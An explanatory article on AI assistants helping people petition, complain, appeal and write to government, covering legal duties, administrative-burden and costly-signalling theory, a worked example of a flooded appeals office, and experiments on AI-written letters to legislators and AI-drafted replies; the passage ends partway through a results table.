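# AI assistants and citizens' petitions, complaints and appeals to government

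## How people petition and contest government, and what an AI assistant does for them

People deal with government largely in writing. They comment on proposed regulations, ask for official records, complain about bad service, appeal when an office refuses them a benefit, and write to the politicians who represent them. Many now do this with an AI assistant built on a large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text and produces text in answer to a prompt. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini give advice and draft text, and some versions also act online for the user. Officials and researchers have started to ask how this help affects the responsiveness of government, meaning who gets an answer, how soon, after how much thought and with what result.

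Google's usage data give some idea of how often people use AI assistants for government business. *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) sorted about 15 million interactions with Google's AI products, all from two weeks in April 2026, by activity. In the United States, the share of non-work conversations about government services and civic obligations was almost twenty times the share of waking time outside work that people spent on them. About half of those conversations took place outside office hours. The multiple is so large partly because people spend very little time on such business. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) puts government business at about 1% of requests to Gemini. Nobody has shown how much of that 1% involves disputes. *4 ways Gemini makes administrative chores quick and easy* (Armstrong,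 2026), a post on Google's blog, reports that licences, fines, fees and taxes made up 40.1% of government and civic use and social services 15.4%, but it puts renewing a licence and fighting a fine in the same category.

### Five channels and their legal duties

US federal agencies make many of their binding rules by notice and comment, which means they publish a proposed rule and take comments from the public before issuing the final version. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, as reproduced on the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act* page, agencies must let "interested persons" submit "written data, views, or arguments". In practice, anyone can comment, including companies. The agency must then consider the relevant matter in the comments and publish a concise statement of the rule's basis and purpose. Courts have added a further duty based on this text. According to *Adoption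 of Recommendations* (2021), by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, an agency whose rule comes before a court has to show that it considered and answered any comment that raised a significant issue. The agency answers in the published rule rather than by letter, so a person whose comment made no new point may find no trace of it.

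The statute does not require agencies to count the comments for and against a rule. ACUS's *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* (2021), an early committee draft, stated that the process "is not a vote or referendum". The recommendation that ACUS adopted two months later took no position on what weight, if any, the number of comments on one side deserves. The organisers of a panel discussion, the Regulatory Transparency Project's *Deep Dive Episode 151*, said that the public treats commenting as voting, while regulators value comments only for technical information. A commenter succeeds if the agency changes the rule, or if a judge later sends the rule back because the agency did not address a significant point.

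A freedom of information (FOI) request asks a public body for records it holds. Anyone may make one in the United Kingdom without giving a reason. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the law, says in *How to write an effective request for information* that a request needs a name, contact details for the reply and a clear description of the information, and that one person may ask on behalf of another, as a solicitor does for a client. The public body has 20 working days to respond. If it has to ask what the requester meant, the 20 days start again, according to *New ICO guidance* from mySociety, the charity that runs the request website WhatDoTheyKnow. The body may refuse if finding the records would cost more than a set limit (£600 for central government, £450 for most other authorities), but it must help the requester narrow the request. It may also refuse vexatious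 requests and withhold exempt material.

These duties still apply when a requester uses AI. In *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, the ICO tells authorities that they must answer an AI-generated request like any other if it meets the formal requirements, and that citing non-existent case law does not by itself make a request invalid. The US Freedom of Information Act likewise lets anyone request records and gives agencies 20 working days to decide, with an extension in unusual circumstances. Unlike the British law, it has no fixed cost ceiling and relies more on fees.

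An FOI requester succeeds by getting the records, though a body that correctly replies that it holds none has also obeyed the law. Disclosure does not change the underlying decision, but people often want the records as evidence for a complaint or an appeal. Answers on a public site can also save others from having to ask, a benefit that mySociety stresses in *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026).

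A complaint goes first to the body that caused the problem, which follows its own complaints procedure. A complainant who remains dissatisfied can turn to an ombudsman, an independent office that investigates complaints about public bodies or regulated firms. In the UK, complaints about government departments reach the parliamentary ombudsman through a member of parliament, but people can take complaints about English councils directly to the ombudsman for councils. Ombudsmen have wide discretion over which cases to investigate. They look for maladministration, such as long delay or wrong advice, and for harm it caused. They do not normally replace a properly made decision with their own. If they uphold a complaint against a public body, they can recommend a remedy such as an apology or compensation. Public bodies usually comply, but they can refuse. In December 2024, British ministers declined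 to pay the compensation that the parliamentary ombudsman had recommended for women affected by changes to the state pension age. Some ombudsmen for private firms have more power. For example, the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service can bind a bank once the customer accepts its decision.

A benefit appeal ends in a decision that binds the department. Only the person whose claim is at stake, or someone acting for them, can appeal. In the UK, the claimant usually has to ask the Department for Work and Pensions to reconsider first, and then has one month to appeal to an independent tribunal, which looks at the facts afresh. In the US, a person whose claim the Social Security Administration has refused can ask for reconsideration, then for a hearing before an administrative law judge, and can eventually go to a federal court. The usual time limit at each step is 60 days. The tribunal must decide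 the case but has no fixed deadline, and waits of many months are common. Success is easy to define here, since the claimant either gets the award or does not, but tribunal statistics miss some successes because a department sometimes concedes before the hearing and the appeal lapses without a ruling.

A letter to a representative carries the weakest legal claim of the five. The US Supreme Court held in *Minnesota State Board for Community Colleges v. Knight* (1984) that the constitutional right to petition does not oblige policymakers to listen or respond. Legislators answer because they want votes or think it is part of the job, and most reserve their time for their own constituents. Some letters state an opinion on a bill, and others ask for casework, which is help with an agency that has lost a file or stopped replying. A legislator's office can press the agency for an explanation but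 cannot decide the case. Someone who asks for help with a stuck pension claim wants the pension, but someone who writes about a bill may be satisfied with a considered reply or may want the legislator to change their vote.

### Explaining, drafting and filing

An assistant can explain a person's rights and options. A user who has lost a benefit may not know that they must ask for reconsideration before going to a tribunal, or that they have only a month to act. Not knowing the rules is one of the burdens that keep people from filing at all.

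In tests of this function, models usually score well but sometimes fail badly. For *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) generated 22,066 questions with reference answers from the UK government's website and put up to 7,355 of them to each of eleven models. Another model, a small Llama, broke every answer into single claims and checked them against the reference. The score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of claims that the reference supports) and recall (the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the reference, capped at one). Without sample answers in the prompt, the models' median scores ran from 0.86 to 0.96. Their averages were lower, 0.75 to 0.87, because some answers failed badly, and no model declined to answer more than 1.4% of the time. Those failures matter more than the median to a person with one appeal and one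 deadline. The scores may also be too high. ChatGPT 5.2 made on average 14 more claims than the reference contained, yet it could reach its median of 0.96 only if the Llama model judged that the reference supported more than nine tenths of the claims in a typical answer.

Officials notice drafting more than any other function. Schmitz and colleagues collected 84 cases from 11 jurisdictions in which officials or reputable outside sources had attributed a change in demand for a public service to AI. They were looking for "agentic flooding", a surge in the number or complexity of requests that AI use causes and that strains the service. In 87% of the cases the mechanism was easily produced, legally sophisticated text, and people almost always handled the rest of the process by hand. Drafting can bring in newcomers. In 2024 Richard Revesz, who then headed the White House office that reviews federal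 regulations, gave the example of someone new to rulemaking who uses generative AI to write a comment. Drafting can also backfire. FOI officers have told the ICO that requests written with AI can be long, broader in scope and harder to interpret. Under the British rules a broad request is more likely to hit the cost limit, and an unclear one can restart the 20-day response period, so a more sophisticated request may get a later answer.

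Some assistants can also file a complaint or appeal and follow it up. Schmitz and colleagues list the relevant abilities as operating a website, attaching documents, watching deadlines, checking on a case and replying without waiting for the user. A columnist in Computer Weekly imagined an assistant that writes and submits an appeal against a council tax band for about 12p. There is still little evidence of assistants filing in this way. Schmitz and colleagues saw no sign of autonomous website navigation in their cases, although their method would tend to miss it. An official can often recognise LLM prose in a long letter, but a short online form looks the same whether a person or an assistant filled it in.

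Jordan, Peixoto and Ramos-Maqueda (2026), in *RADAR*, separately tested how well AI explains public services and how well it acts on government websites in 166 countries. To test explanation, they asked four models about 20 services, including contesting a tax assessment. Other models graded the replies, giving credit for claims based on official sources, but the study did not check accuracy against each country's rules. To test action, they sent automated agents to find out where to obtain a birth certificate and to go as far as the login page. Explanation scored higher than average agent performance in every country, by a mean of 2.37 points out of ten. Because the tasks and grading differed, the direction of that gap means more than its size. The agents worked from US servers and did not try to get past bot controls, and developers have released stronger models since the tests in spring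 2026. When a portal blocks an agent, the user learns only that the task did not finish. A claimant who believes the appeal has been filed may discover the failure after the deadline has passed.

### Individual help and organised campaigns

The same three functions serve two different kinds of user. One is a person with a personal case, who knows facts nobody else can supply, such as what the assessor asked or which letter never arrived. The other is an organiser who wants many people to send messages for the same purpose. Most of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues found involved ordinary users acting in good faith, but a few involved organised campaigns against a service, such as bulk challenges to names on US voter rolls. Some businesses, such as claims management companies, fall between the two. These companies file standard claims for large numbers of clients, each with a real case,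 and keep a share of what they win.

ACUS uses three easily confused terms for comments on rules. Mass comments arrive in large volumes and include organised submissions of identical text. Computer-generated comments have content that software wrote. Falsely attributed comments carry the name of someone who did not submit them. If a retired nurse has an assistant write her one comment, that comment is computer-generated but is not part of a mass campaign. A union whose members all sign the same letter is running a mass comment campaign, whether or not it uses AI. ACUS says it does not regard mass participation as a problem in itself. False attribution is a problem because it deceives the agency and wrongs the person whose name appears. Disputes over campaigns are often about whether the named senders agreed, as with the 20,000 emails to a Californian air quality agency that, according to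 Planning Magazine, an AI platform may have helped to generate.

Whether messages come from an organised campaign or an individual matters to the public body receiving them. Revesz reported that one agency used software to reduce 300,000 comments on a proposed rule to 30,000 distinct ones. Such software relies on similar wording, so it may miss duplicates if an organiser has an AI assistant word each message differently. In the UK, the Information Commissioner's Office tells authorities that they may consider refusing freedom of information requests as vexatious when a group uses AI to send many related requests as part of a campaign. This ground does not apply to an individual's single clumsy request.

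### Four parts of responsiveness

Responsiveness has four parts: whether the public body replies, how soon, whether it considers the substance, and whether the outcome changes. A body can do well on some of these and badly on others. An authority can answer an FOI request promptly, on the twentieth day, but refuse it unlawfully. A tribunal may take a year to decide a claim but consider it carefully and award full payment. An agency may rewrite a rule because of a comment but never reply to its author.

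Consideration is the hardest part to observe, since it happens in an official's head or in a meeting. Researchers usually have to infer it from the reply, for instance by checking whether it addresses the writer's particular argument. That inference was never very reliable, and it becomes less so once officials have assistants too. In *Ticking the Boxes*, Aida imagines a US housing agency that uses AI to analyse all the comments on a rule and draft the responses. The public might receive fuller and more individual answers than before, although nobody at the agency had read even the best comments in full.

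Studies of AI-assisted petitioning therefore measure different things. An experiment that sends letters to legislators can record the replies and how long they took. Official statistics show how many requests a public body received and how many it answered on time. Tribunal and ombudsman records come closest to measuring outcomes, but the number of successful appeals may rise only because more people appeal, even if each claimant's chances stay the same.

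## What theory predicts when writing to government becomes cheap

Long before AI assistants existed, economists and political scientists studied how the time and trouble of dealing with government affect who asks for what. Their theories predict that when this takes less time and trouble, more people will file, and officials will learn less from the fact that someone bothered to write.

### Three costs of dealing with government

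In *Administrative Burden*, Moynihan, Herd and Harvey (2014) divided the costs of dealing with government into three types. Learning costs are the effort of finding out that a service exists, whether one qualifies and how to claim it. Compliance costs are the work of filling in forms, supplying documents and meeting officials' demands. Psychological costs include stigma, stress and the feeling of losing control over one's affairs.

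Their evidence came mostly from US benefit programmes. In surveys about a tax credit for low-paid workers, 43% of eligible people had never heard of it and 33% wrongly thought they did not qualify. Among people who had not signed up for food stamps, 40% gave the paperwork as a reason. The evidence on psychological costs was weaker. In one experiment, letters meant to reduce the stigma of the tax credit did not increase claims.

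Schmitz and colleagues matched these costs to what AI assistants can do. The table adds what the assistant leaves to the person.

| Cost | What an assistant can take over | What stays with the person |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Summarising the rules, comparing the person's details with them, watching for new entitlements | Judging whether the advice is right |
| Compliance | Writing legal text, operating websites, assembling documents, tracking deadlines | Medical examinations, interviews, facts that only the person knows |
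| Psychological | Remembering the case history, checking on progress, handling rejections and follow-up calls | Stigma, and the wait for money they need |

Most people now use assistants to draft text and do the rest by hand, so assistants should reduce the burden most in channels that accept long free-form letters. Moynihan and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who got human help with the food stamp form applied almost 80% more often than people who only learned that they were eligible. Webb's *Using administrative burden to assess new feature ideas* describes how the British government's AI Studio already uses the three costs to come up with AI agents for citizens.

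Moynihan and colleagues did not think every burden was bad. An office that pays benefits only to people on low incomes has to check incomes, which creates work for claimants. Nearly everyone entitled to Social Security pensions takes them up, but at the time only about two thirds of those eligible for food stamps did so.

### Who files, and whom an ordeal keeps out

In the simplest model of filing, a person files if the expected benefit exceeds the value they place on the time and trouble it takes. The expected benefit is the chance of success multiplied by the value of success. Someone with a 30% chance of winning £1,000 has an expected benefit of £300. They won't appeal if they value the time and trouble at £400, but they will if an assistant reduces that to £50.

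An assistant can also change the expected benefit of writing, by strengthening the argument or by changing what the person believes about their chances. Many people underestimate what they stand to gain, and an assistant that explains the rules accurately can correct this. One that exaggerates their chances will lead people to file appeals that fail.

Real people do not calculate this way. They put off unpleasant tasks, stick with the status quo and fail to decide when they have too many choices, so a burden that looks trivial to an administrator can stop them altogether. Schmitz and colleagues argue that the rule still often describes a whole population's behaviour well. For example, reports rose by 33% after Boston introduced an app for requesting city services.

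Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, argued that the burden of applying can be useful. They used the word "ordeal" for a burden that achieves nothing in itself, such as a tedious procedure. Suppose one person would gain 100 units of well-being from a payment and another only 10. If the effort of applying takes 11 units from each, the first applies and comes out 89 ahead, while the second stays away. The government office has found the needier person without measuring need, though 11 units were wasted on the application. If an assistant cuts the loss to 5 units, both apply, and the office has to find another way to tell them apart.

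The argument holds only if, as Nichols and Zeckhauser themselves stated, the ordeal is substantially more of a burden for impostors than for the people the programme is meant to help. Suppose the needier person is too ill to manage the forms, so her burden from applying is 120 units, while the other person is healthy and good at paperwork, so his is only 5. Then only the less needy person applies. Zeckhauser (2020), in *Strategic sorting*, gave real examples of such failures in health care. A severely sick single parent with three children may be unable to sit in a waiting room, and some Canadian patients with eating disorders, including those with the riskiest medical histories, dropped out of the queue when waits were long.

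A further difficulty with appeals and complaints is that an ordeal sorts people by how much they expect to gain, while a tribunal or an ombudsman has to decide who is right. If appealing costs £300, a claimant with a weak case, say a 10% chance of winning £5,000, will go ahead because the expected benefit is £500. A claimant with a strong case, say a 90% chance of winning £200, will give up because the expected benefit is only £180.

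Field studies give the screening argument only partial support. *Take-Up and Targeting* (Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, 2019) reports a randomised experiment with about 30,000 people in Pennsylvania, aged 60 or over, who were probably eligible for food stamps but had not enrolled. One group received a letter telling them they were probably eligible, another received the letter and an offer of help by telephone, and a control group received neither. After nine months, 11% of the letter-only group had enrolled, compared with 18% of the group offered help and 6% of the control group. The people who enrolled because of the letters or the help had higher incomes and better health than the average control-group enrollee, as ordeal theory predicts. However, about 75% of applications succeeded in all three groups, so easier filing did not raise the share that failed. About 70% of the people who got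 a letter never called, and they looked needier than those who did. An AI assistant may miss the same people, since it helps only those who think to ask.

Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, studied the opposite change, in which applying became harder. When the US Social Security Administration closed field offices, which help people apply for disability benefits, applications nearby fell by 10% but the number of recipients fell by 16%. If the extra trouble had mainly deterred weak claims, recipients would have fallen by less than applications. The losses were largest among people with moderately severe conditions and little education. *Ordeal Mechanisms in Targeting* reported a field experiment on a cash transfer programme in Indonesia, which found that ordeals can make applicants sort themselves. But the model fitted to its data implied that waits would have to triple, to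 nine hours or more, to produce any detectable extra sorting.

All three studies concern benefit applications and none involved AI, but they are evidence against the assumption that paperwork mostly holds back bad claims.

### A worked example of a flooded office

Officials plan a service for the number of people they expect to use it, as the Dutch research organisation TNO pointed out in *When AI floods government services* (2026). They therefore allow for many people giving up, often without saying so. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions does this openly by basing its benefit budgets on past take-up rates.

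A hypothetical office that decides appeals has 15,000 staff hours a year. Each year 10,000 people have grounds to appeal. Their expected benefits, after allowing for the chance of losing, range evenly from £0 to £1,000, and each person files if the benefit exceeds the cost of filing. If filing costs £600, the 4,000 people with more than that to gain will file. If it costs £100, 9,000 will. Staff spend three hours on an appeal, or six if the letter is long and full of legal argument they have to check.

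| Cost of filing | Hours per case | Cases filed | Hours needed | Decided in the year | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £600 | 3 | 4,000 | 12,000 | 4,000 | 0 |
| £100 | 3 | 9,000 | 27,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| £600 | 6 | 4,000 | 24,000 | 2,500 | 1,500 |
| £100 | 6 | 9,000 | 54,000 | 2,500 | 6,500 |

Before filing becomes easier, the office has 3,000 hours to spare. Easier filing leaves it with a backlog of almost ten months' work, or more than two and a half years' work if letters also get longer. If nothing else changes, the backlog grows by the same number of cases the following year.

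Who waits depends on how the office orders the queue. If it decides cases in random order, or in order of arrival with everyone equally likely to be early, the 4,000 people who would have filed anyway are no longer sure of a decision within the year. About 1,800 of them wait if each case takes three hours, and about 2,900 if each takes six. If the office starts with the largest sums and each case takes three hours, it can decide every case worth more than £500, and none of those 4,000 has to wait. The people who wait then have less money at stake, but £300 may matter more to a family without savings than £900 does to a homeowner.

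People who do not use an assistant can wait longer for a decision even if they file no more cases than before. Suppose assistants make filing easier for only half the population. That half files 4,500 cases and the other half still files 2,000, so an office that can decide 5,000 cases a year receives 6,500. Nearly a quarter of the people who filed without an assistant now wait into the next year, whereas before they all had a decision in time.

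Easier filing can leave appellants better off as a group despite the backlog. At the start, the 4,000 appellants expect to gain £3.2 million but spend time and trouble worth £2.4 million, for a net gain of £0.8 million. With easier filing and three-hour cases, the 5,000 decided cases are worth about £2.75 million and all 9,000 appellants together spend only £0.9 million, so the net gain rises to about £1.85 million. If cases take six hours, it falls to about £0.5 million, so the extra length leaves appellants worse off than before assistants arrived. These figures leave out the harm of waiting and the cost to taxpayers.

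Schmitz and colleagues call a surge like this one agentic flooding if AI agents caused it. They count ordinary chatbots as agents, since most can at least search the web. The term excludes increases that the office can absorb and backlogs caused by staff cuts. Flooding is "quantitative" when the number of requests rises, as in the second row of the table, and "qualitative" when requests become more complex, as in the third row, where the office falls behind although nobody new has filed. Half of the 84 cases they collected showed both forms. The difference matters for any remedy, because a cap on the number of requests per person does not limit their length.

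A long queue also changes who files. Money in two years is worth less than money next month, so some people will decide not to appeal, which will partly limit the surge. The queue then acts as an ordeal that deters some people from filing. Deshpande and Li found that congestion at neighbouring offices probably did more to reduce disability claims than longer journeys or lost information did. An assistant can check on a case daily but cannot move it up the queue. Zeckhauser observed that waiting sorts people well only if it burdens them all roughly equally. Waiting is harder for a claimant whose rent depends on the decision than for one with savings.

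### Effort as a signal

The cost of writing has also given officials information. If a letter takes £600 worth of effort, an official can infer that the matter is worth at least £600 to the writer. Economists call this a costly signal, after a 1973 model by Michael Spence in which able workers get a degree because they find it easier than others do. In the example above, people who file at a cost of £600 have £800 at stake on average. At a cost of £100 the average falls to £550. At no cost it falls to £500, the average for everyone with grounds to appeal, so officials learn nothing about a writer's stake from receiving a letter.

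The idea applies to politics, where representatives want to know how strongly constituents feel. Chen, Lee and Marble (2018) noted in *How Policymakers Evaluate Online versus Offline Constituent Messages* that it implies officials may take an email as a sign of weaker concern than a visit, because an email takes less effort.

Part of this signal disappeared before AI. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* describes how interest groups filled legislators' inboxes with form letters once email made extra messages almost free. It proposes that legislators stopped judging information by how expensive it was to produce and relied on whether they trusted the source. But senior congressional staff told the Congressional Management Foundation that individually written messages still carried more weight than form messages, according to the essay *Writing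 Your Representatives*, which warns that such answers may make the staff look good. AI assistants can now make individually worded messages almost free to produce too.

The best measurements of what happens when writing loses its value as a signal come from hiring. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where applicants send a short proposal and a price. Before LLMs, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored to the job improved an applicant's chances as much as cutting the price by $26, when prices ranged from $30 to $250. After LLMs spread, employers gave much less weight to tailoring, and tailored proposals no longer predicted that the worker would finish the job. When Galdin and Silbert used data from before LLMs to simulate a market in which proposals carried no signal, employers hired the most able fifth of workers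 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

Government differs from this market in two ways, one that makes the loss of signal more harmful and one that makes it less so. Employers in the simulation came out very slightly ahead because lower wages made up for the weaker hires, but a public office that misjudges its mail has no such saving. However, an employer reads a proposal for signs of ability, while a tribunal is supposed to look at the facts of the case regardless of the effort put into the letter. The loss of signal should therefore matter most for letters to representatives, where strength of feeling is part of the message. It should matter less for benefit appeals, except where staff use the quality of the writing to guess which files deserve a closer look.

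Officials who can no longer learn from the text may turn to what they already know about the sender. Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, analysed an employer who sees each applicant's work history but must infer other qualities from materials that some applicants polish more easily than others. As skill at polishing varies more among applicants with similar histories, the socially best rule comes close to choosing on history alone. A public office following the same logic would rely on its own records, but many people write to an office because its records about them are wrong. Qian and Yu also describe a partial remedy of keeping a second route open for some of the people whom the record would exclude.

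*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) models senders of high and low ability who can buy AI help, and assumes that able senders have a larger cost advantage in producing evidence than in producing polished text. In some versions of the model, able senders still distinguish themselves, though they may have to improve what they send much more, and at greater expense, than before. For a benefit claimant, the evidence needed might be a specialist's report, and a claimant who cannot afford one would face a new burden in place of the burden of writing.

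### Whether the old frictions deserve defending

The Princeton computer scientist Narayanan, in *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*, collected evidence on 50 kinds of message that now take little effort to produce with AI, including letters to elected officials, comments on regulations and freedom of information requests. In each case the organisation had relied, usually without planning to, on most people not bothering. Narayanan's strongest evidence is again about job applications, and comes from a study by Cui, Dias and Ye of five million cover letters. AI raised callback rates by 51%, while the link between tailoring a letter and getting a callback weakened by 51%, and employers paid more attention to work history.

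A friction can be useful to an organisation and still be unfair. Herd, Hoynes and colleagues (2023), in *Administrative Burden as a Mechanism of Inequality in Policy Implementation*, argued that burdens are both a source and a consequence of inequality. Some politicians have imposed burdens on purpose. US states once used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting. In Wisconsin, two governors raised enrolment in public health insurance by simplifying forms and renewals, and a later governor introduced a processing fee for renewal. Moynihan and colleagues call this "hidden politics", because few people notice a change to a form, and a politician can defend it as fraud prevention while intending to shrink the programme. In Computer Weekly's *Flood warning*, Tom Loosemore, a partner at the consultancy Public Digital, called Britain's reliance on friction "both unfair and politically convenient".

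These positions are compatible, because friction rationed scarce staff time and often did so by turning away people with good claims. The practical disagreement is over what should replace it. An office that does nothing ends up with a queue, which is unfair in its own way, while charging fees or demanding proof of identity creates new friction. Loosemore expects governments to clarify or tighten many of their rules, and regrets that this will remove grey areas of policy. More staff or simpler procedures would avoid the choice but would cost money and take time.

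### Predictions that evidence can test

If the effort of filing held people back, filings should rise most where filing used to be hard and the stakes are high, as in tax disputes and benefit appeals. They should rise little where a short form was already enough. An equal rise everywhere would suggest another cause, such as a recession or a change in the law.

The share of claims that succeed should fall as filings rise if friction mostly kept out weak claims. It should hold steady, as it did in the Pennsylvania experiment, or rise if friction mostly kept out people with good claims. This test is imperfect because assistants may also improve the presentation of cases that people would have brought anyway. A second check is whether new filers are better or worse off than existing claimants. The Pennsylvania results suggest that they will be somewhat better off, although many AI services are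 built in the hope that they will be poorer.

Qualitative flooding should increase staff hours per case and slow decisions, even where the number of requests stays flat. Official statistics that count only requests will not show this. People who write without AI should also wait longer, because their requests are in the same queue.

If effort worked as a signal, a well-written individual letter should help its sender less than it used to, and officials should give more weight to things an assistant cannot easily supply, such as an address in the district, an earlier meeting or a link to an organisation they trust. Researchers can test this by sending officials letters that differ only in whether they appear to come from a person or a machine, and comparing the replies.

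## Experiments on letters to elected representatives

In 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, ran a field experiment on how elected officials respond to AI-written mail. They feared that a campaign or a foreign government could use a language model to invent thousands of constituents and mislead legislators about what voters want. Their experiment, published in 2023, is still the main evidence on how officials respond to such mail. Researchers later ran experiments on the use of AI by legislators' offices to write replies.

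### The field experiment of 2020

Kreps and Kriner chose six issues: gun control, reproductive rights, policing, taxes, health and education. Undergraduates associated with a student political society wrote emails arguing for a right-wing or a left-wing position on each. According to the Cornell press release *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* (Blackwood, 2023), the researchers trained GPT-3, then OpenAI's most advanced model, on 12 of these emails, one for each side of each issue. GPT-3 then wrote 100 emails for each side of each issue, or 1,200 in all.

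The researchers invented the senders by combining common first names from the Social Security Administration with common surnames from the Census Bureau, as Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* (2023) explains. They phoned about 30 legislative offices in seven states to ask how much email arrived each week, so that they could choose a pace that would avoid triggering spam filters. A program then sent an email every other day. It sent 32,398 emails to 7,132 state legislators, or between four and five each, and roughly half were written by humans and half by AI.

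Legislators answered 17.3% of the human-written emails and 15.4% of those written by GPT-3. The GPT-3 emails received about 2,500 replies, roughly one-ninth fewer than the 2,800 or so that the human-written emails received. The gap of 1.9 percentage points is statistically significant. A simple calculation that treats every email as independent gives a margin of error of about plus or minus 0.8 points.

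The gap in reply rates varied by issue. Kreps and Kriner's own Brookings article, *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, reports virtually identical rates on gun control and health. On education, legislators answered the AI letters slightly more often, but that difference could be chance. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, the reply rate for AI letters was about four percentage points lower. With about 2,700 emails of each type per issue, the margin of error for a single issue is about two points, so there could be a small gap on gun control and health, and the four-point gaps are probably real. The cause of the four-point gaps is unclear. Obvious mistakes by the model do not explain them, because GPT-3 had particular trouble writing consistent right-wing letters on gun control, where reply rates were nearly the same.

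Neither type of letter came from a constituent. Students at one university wrote the human letters, and the program sent them to legislators across the country under false names. Comparing the two types isolates the effect of the wording but does not show how legislators would have responded to a real constituent, who could have mentioned a local school or a meeting with the legislator and might have received more replies than either type did.

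### How offices spotted the fakes

Some legislators later told the researchers what had made them suspicious, according to The New Republic's *Here’s What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*, by a former congressman. Some disregarded any email whose writer did not claim to live in the district. Others knew their districts so well that they did not answer people whose names they did not recognise. One, from a less affluent district, said that his constituents "write like they talk", so he treated the more formal AI letters as spam or as mail from elsewhere. Some letters also contained plain errors, such as one from a "Rebecca Johnson" who described herself as a single father.

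A determined impostor could avoid most of these traps. John Kaehny, who runs the watchdog group Reinvent Albany, told Gothamist that a malicious sender might take real names from a voter database. Kreps and Kriner expected better models to make fewer errors, and noted that local knowledge is less help to national legislators, whose districts are large. The New Republic inadvertently showed how hard it is to tell human letters from AI ones. It printed the openings of two letters against gun control, one by a student and one by GPT-3, with the labels reversed from those in the researchers' own article.

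The same clues can count against real constituents. An AI assistant asked to tidy up a letter may make it more formal and remove the local detail, producing the kind of letter these legislators ignored. The risk is greatest for people who rarely write formal letters, who also have the most to gain from help. They can reduce it by giving their address and keeping facts that only a resident would know.

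Kreps and Kriner also hoped that software would identify machine-written text, and cited accuracy rates close to 90%. If such a program were equally accurate on human and machine text, it would wrongly flag about 100 of every 1,000 letters written without AI. Even a perfect detector could not distinguish false senders from the many real constituents who now use AI.

### The ethics of the design

The experiment deceived thousands of officials and used their staff's time. If each of the roughly 5,300 replies took five minutes, offices spent about 440 hours writing to people who did not exist. Real constituents may have waited longer as a result. The university gave the project an extra review because of the deception.

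Accounts differ on how many legislators the researchers contacted afterwards. The New Republic reports that every legislator received a message explaining the study and the reason for the deception, while Gothamist reports that the researchers contacted some of them. The explanation did not satisfy a West Virginia delegate, whose objections were taken up in the newspaper column *There Probably Needs to Be a Law* (Erickson, 2023). The column wrongly stated that AI had generated all the letters. Telling legislators about the deception is fair to them, but it also gives them a reason to doubt real letters they receive later.

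Political scientists have often accepted this kind of deception because it lets them detect discrimination that officials would not admit to. *Can We Reduce Deception in Elite Field Experiments?* (Landgrave 2021) reports an experiment with state legislative offices that examined whether researchers could use less deception. To study AI-written mail, researchers could recruit real constituents with real opinions and randomly assign some of them to use an assistant. Nobody would need a false name, and the result would apply directly to the people who now write this way.

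### Why a reply does not show influence

Kreps and Kriner took a reply as a sign that the office found the letter credible, since a busy legislator was unlikely to answer an obvious robot. The assumption is reasonable but does not always hold. The legislator who received Rebecca Johnson's letter did not take it at face value, and wrote back to ask about the contradiction, while also agreeing with her about guns and asking to meet. Another legislator accepted the letter from "Margaret", supposedly a 15-year-old whose friend had had an abortion, as genuine and thanked her for supporting access to reproductive health care.

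A reply is also little guide to what the legislator will do. The experiment did not track votes, bills or speeches, and an office can warmly thank a writer for a view it will never adopt. The former congressman recalled in The New Republic that his briefing before a vote usually included a tally of emails and calls, so an invented constituent could have some influence even without getting a reply.

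Kreps and Kriner were worried about mass campaigns, but they sent each legislator only four or five emails. Their experiment can show whether a single AI letter passes as human, but not whether thousands of them would change a legislator's idea of public opinion, or whether staff would notice the surge and discard them all.

### What has changed since GPT-3

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with a current model. The nearest recent evidence is about persuading ordinary people. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared talking to one of four AI chatbots with watching a 30-to-60-second video of a human advocate. On immigration, all four chatbots changed opinions more than the video did. The chatbots had an advantage, because they wrote 614 words in a typical conversation and could respond to what each person said.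 A letter to a legislator cannot adapt in this way, and legislators also have a party, a voting record and many other letters to consider. The study does show that the weak prose models wrote in 2020 is a poor guide to what they can write now.

In 2020 few legislative staff had any reason to suspect that a language model had written a constituent's email, but many now use such models themselves. Better writing by the models should close the gap that Kreps and Kriner found between reply rates for human and AI letters. Wider suspicion, however, could lower both rates, and comparing them only with each other would not reveal this. A repeat of the experiment would need a further comparison, for instance with letters from senders whose address the office can verify.

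### When the office uses AI to reply

Kreps also worked on the opposite problem, that offices receive more mail than they can answer properly. Fu, Newman, Kreps and colleagues built Dispatch, a program that imitates the work of answering constituents, for *Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication* (2023). They recruited 120 Americans who had listed politics as a hobby, and each played a legislator's staffer answering three emails. The emails came from open letters that several people had sent through Resistbot, a service for writing to politicians, on subjects such as health insurance and climate change.

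The researchers divided the participants at random into three groups of 40. The first group wrote without help. The second could ask GPT-3 for suggestions while writing and choose from five sentences. The third could press a button to get a complete draft and then edit it. Afterwards, 1,000 other people rated replies on whether they were "helpful and reasonable", and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

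| | No AI help | Sentence suggestions | Whole drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average minutes to answer three emails | 16.4 | 15.8 | 8.5 |
| Share of the final text that came from GPT-3 | 0% | 51% | 76% |
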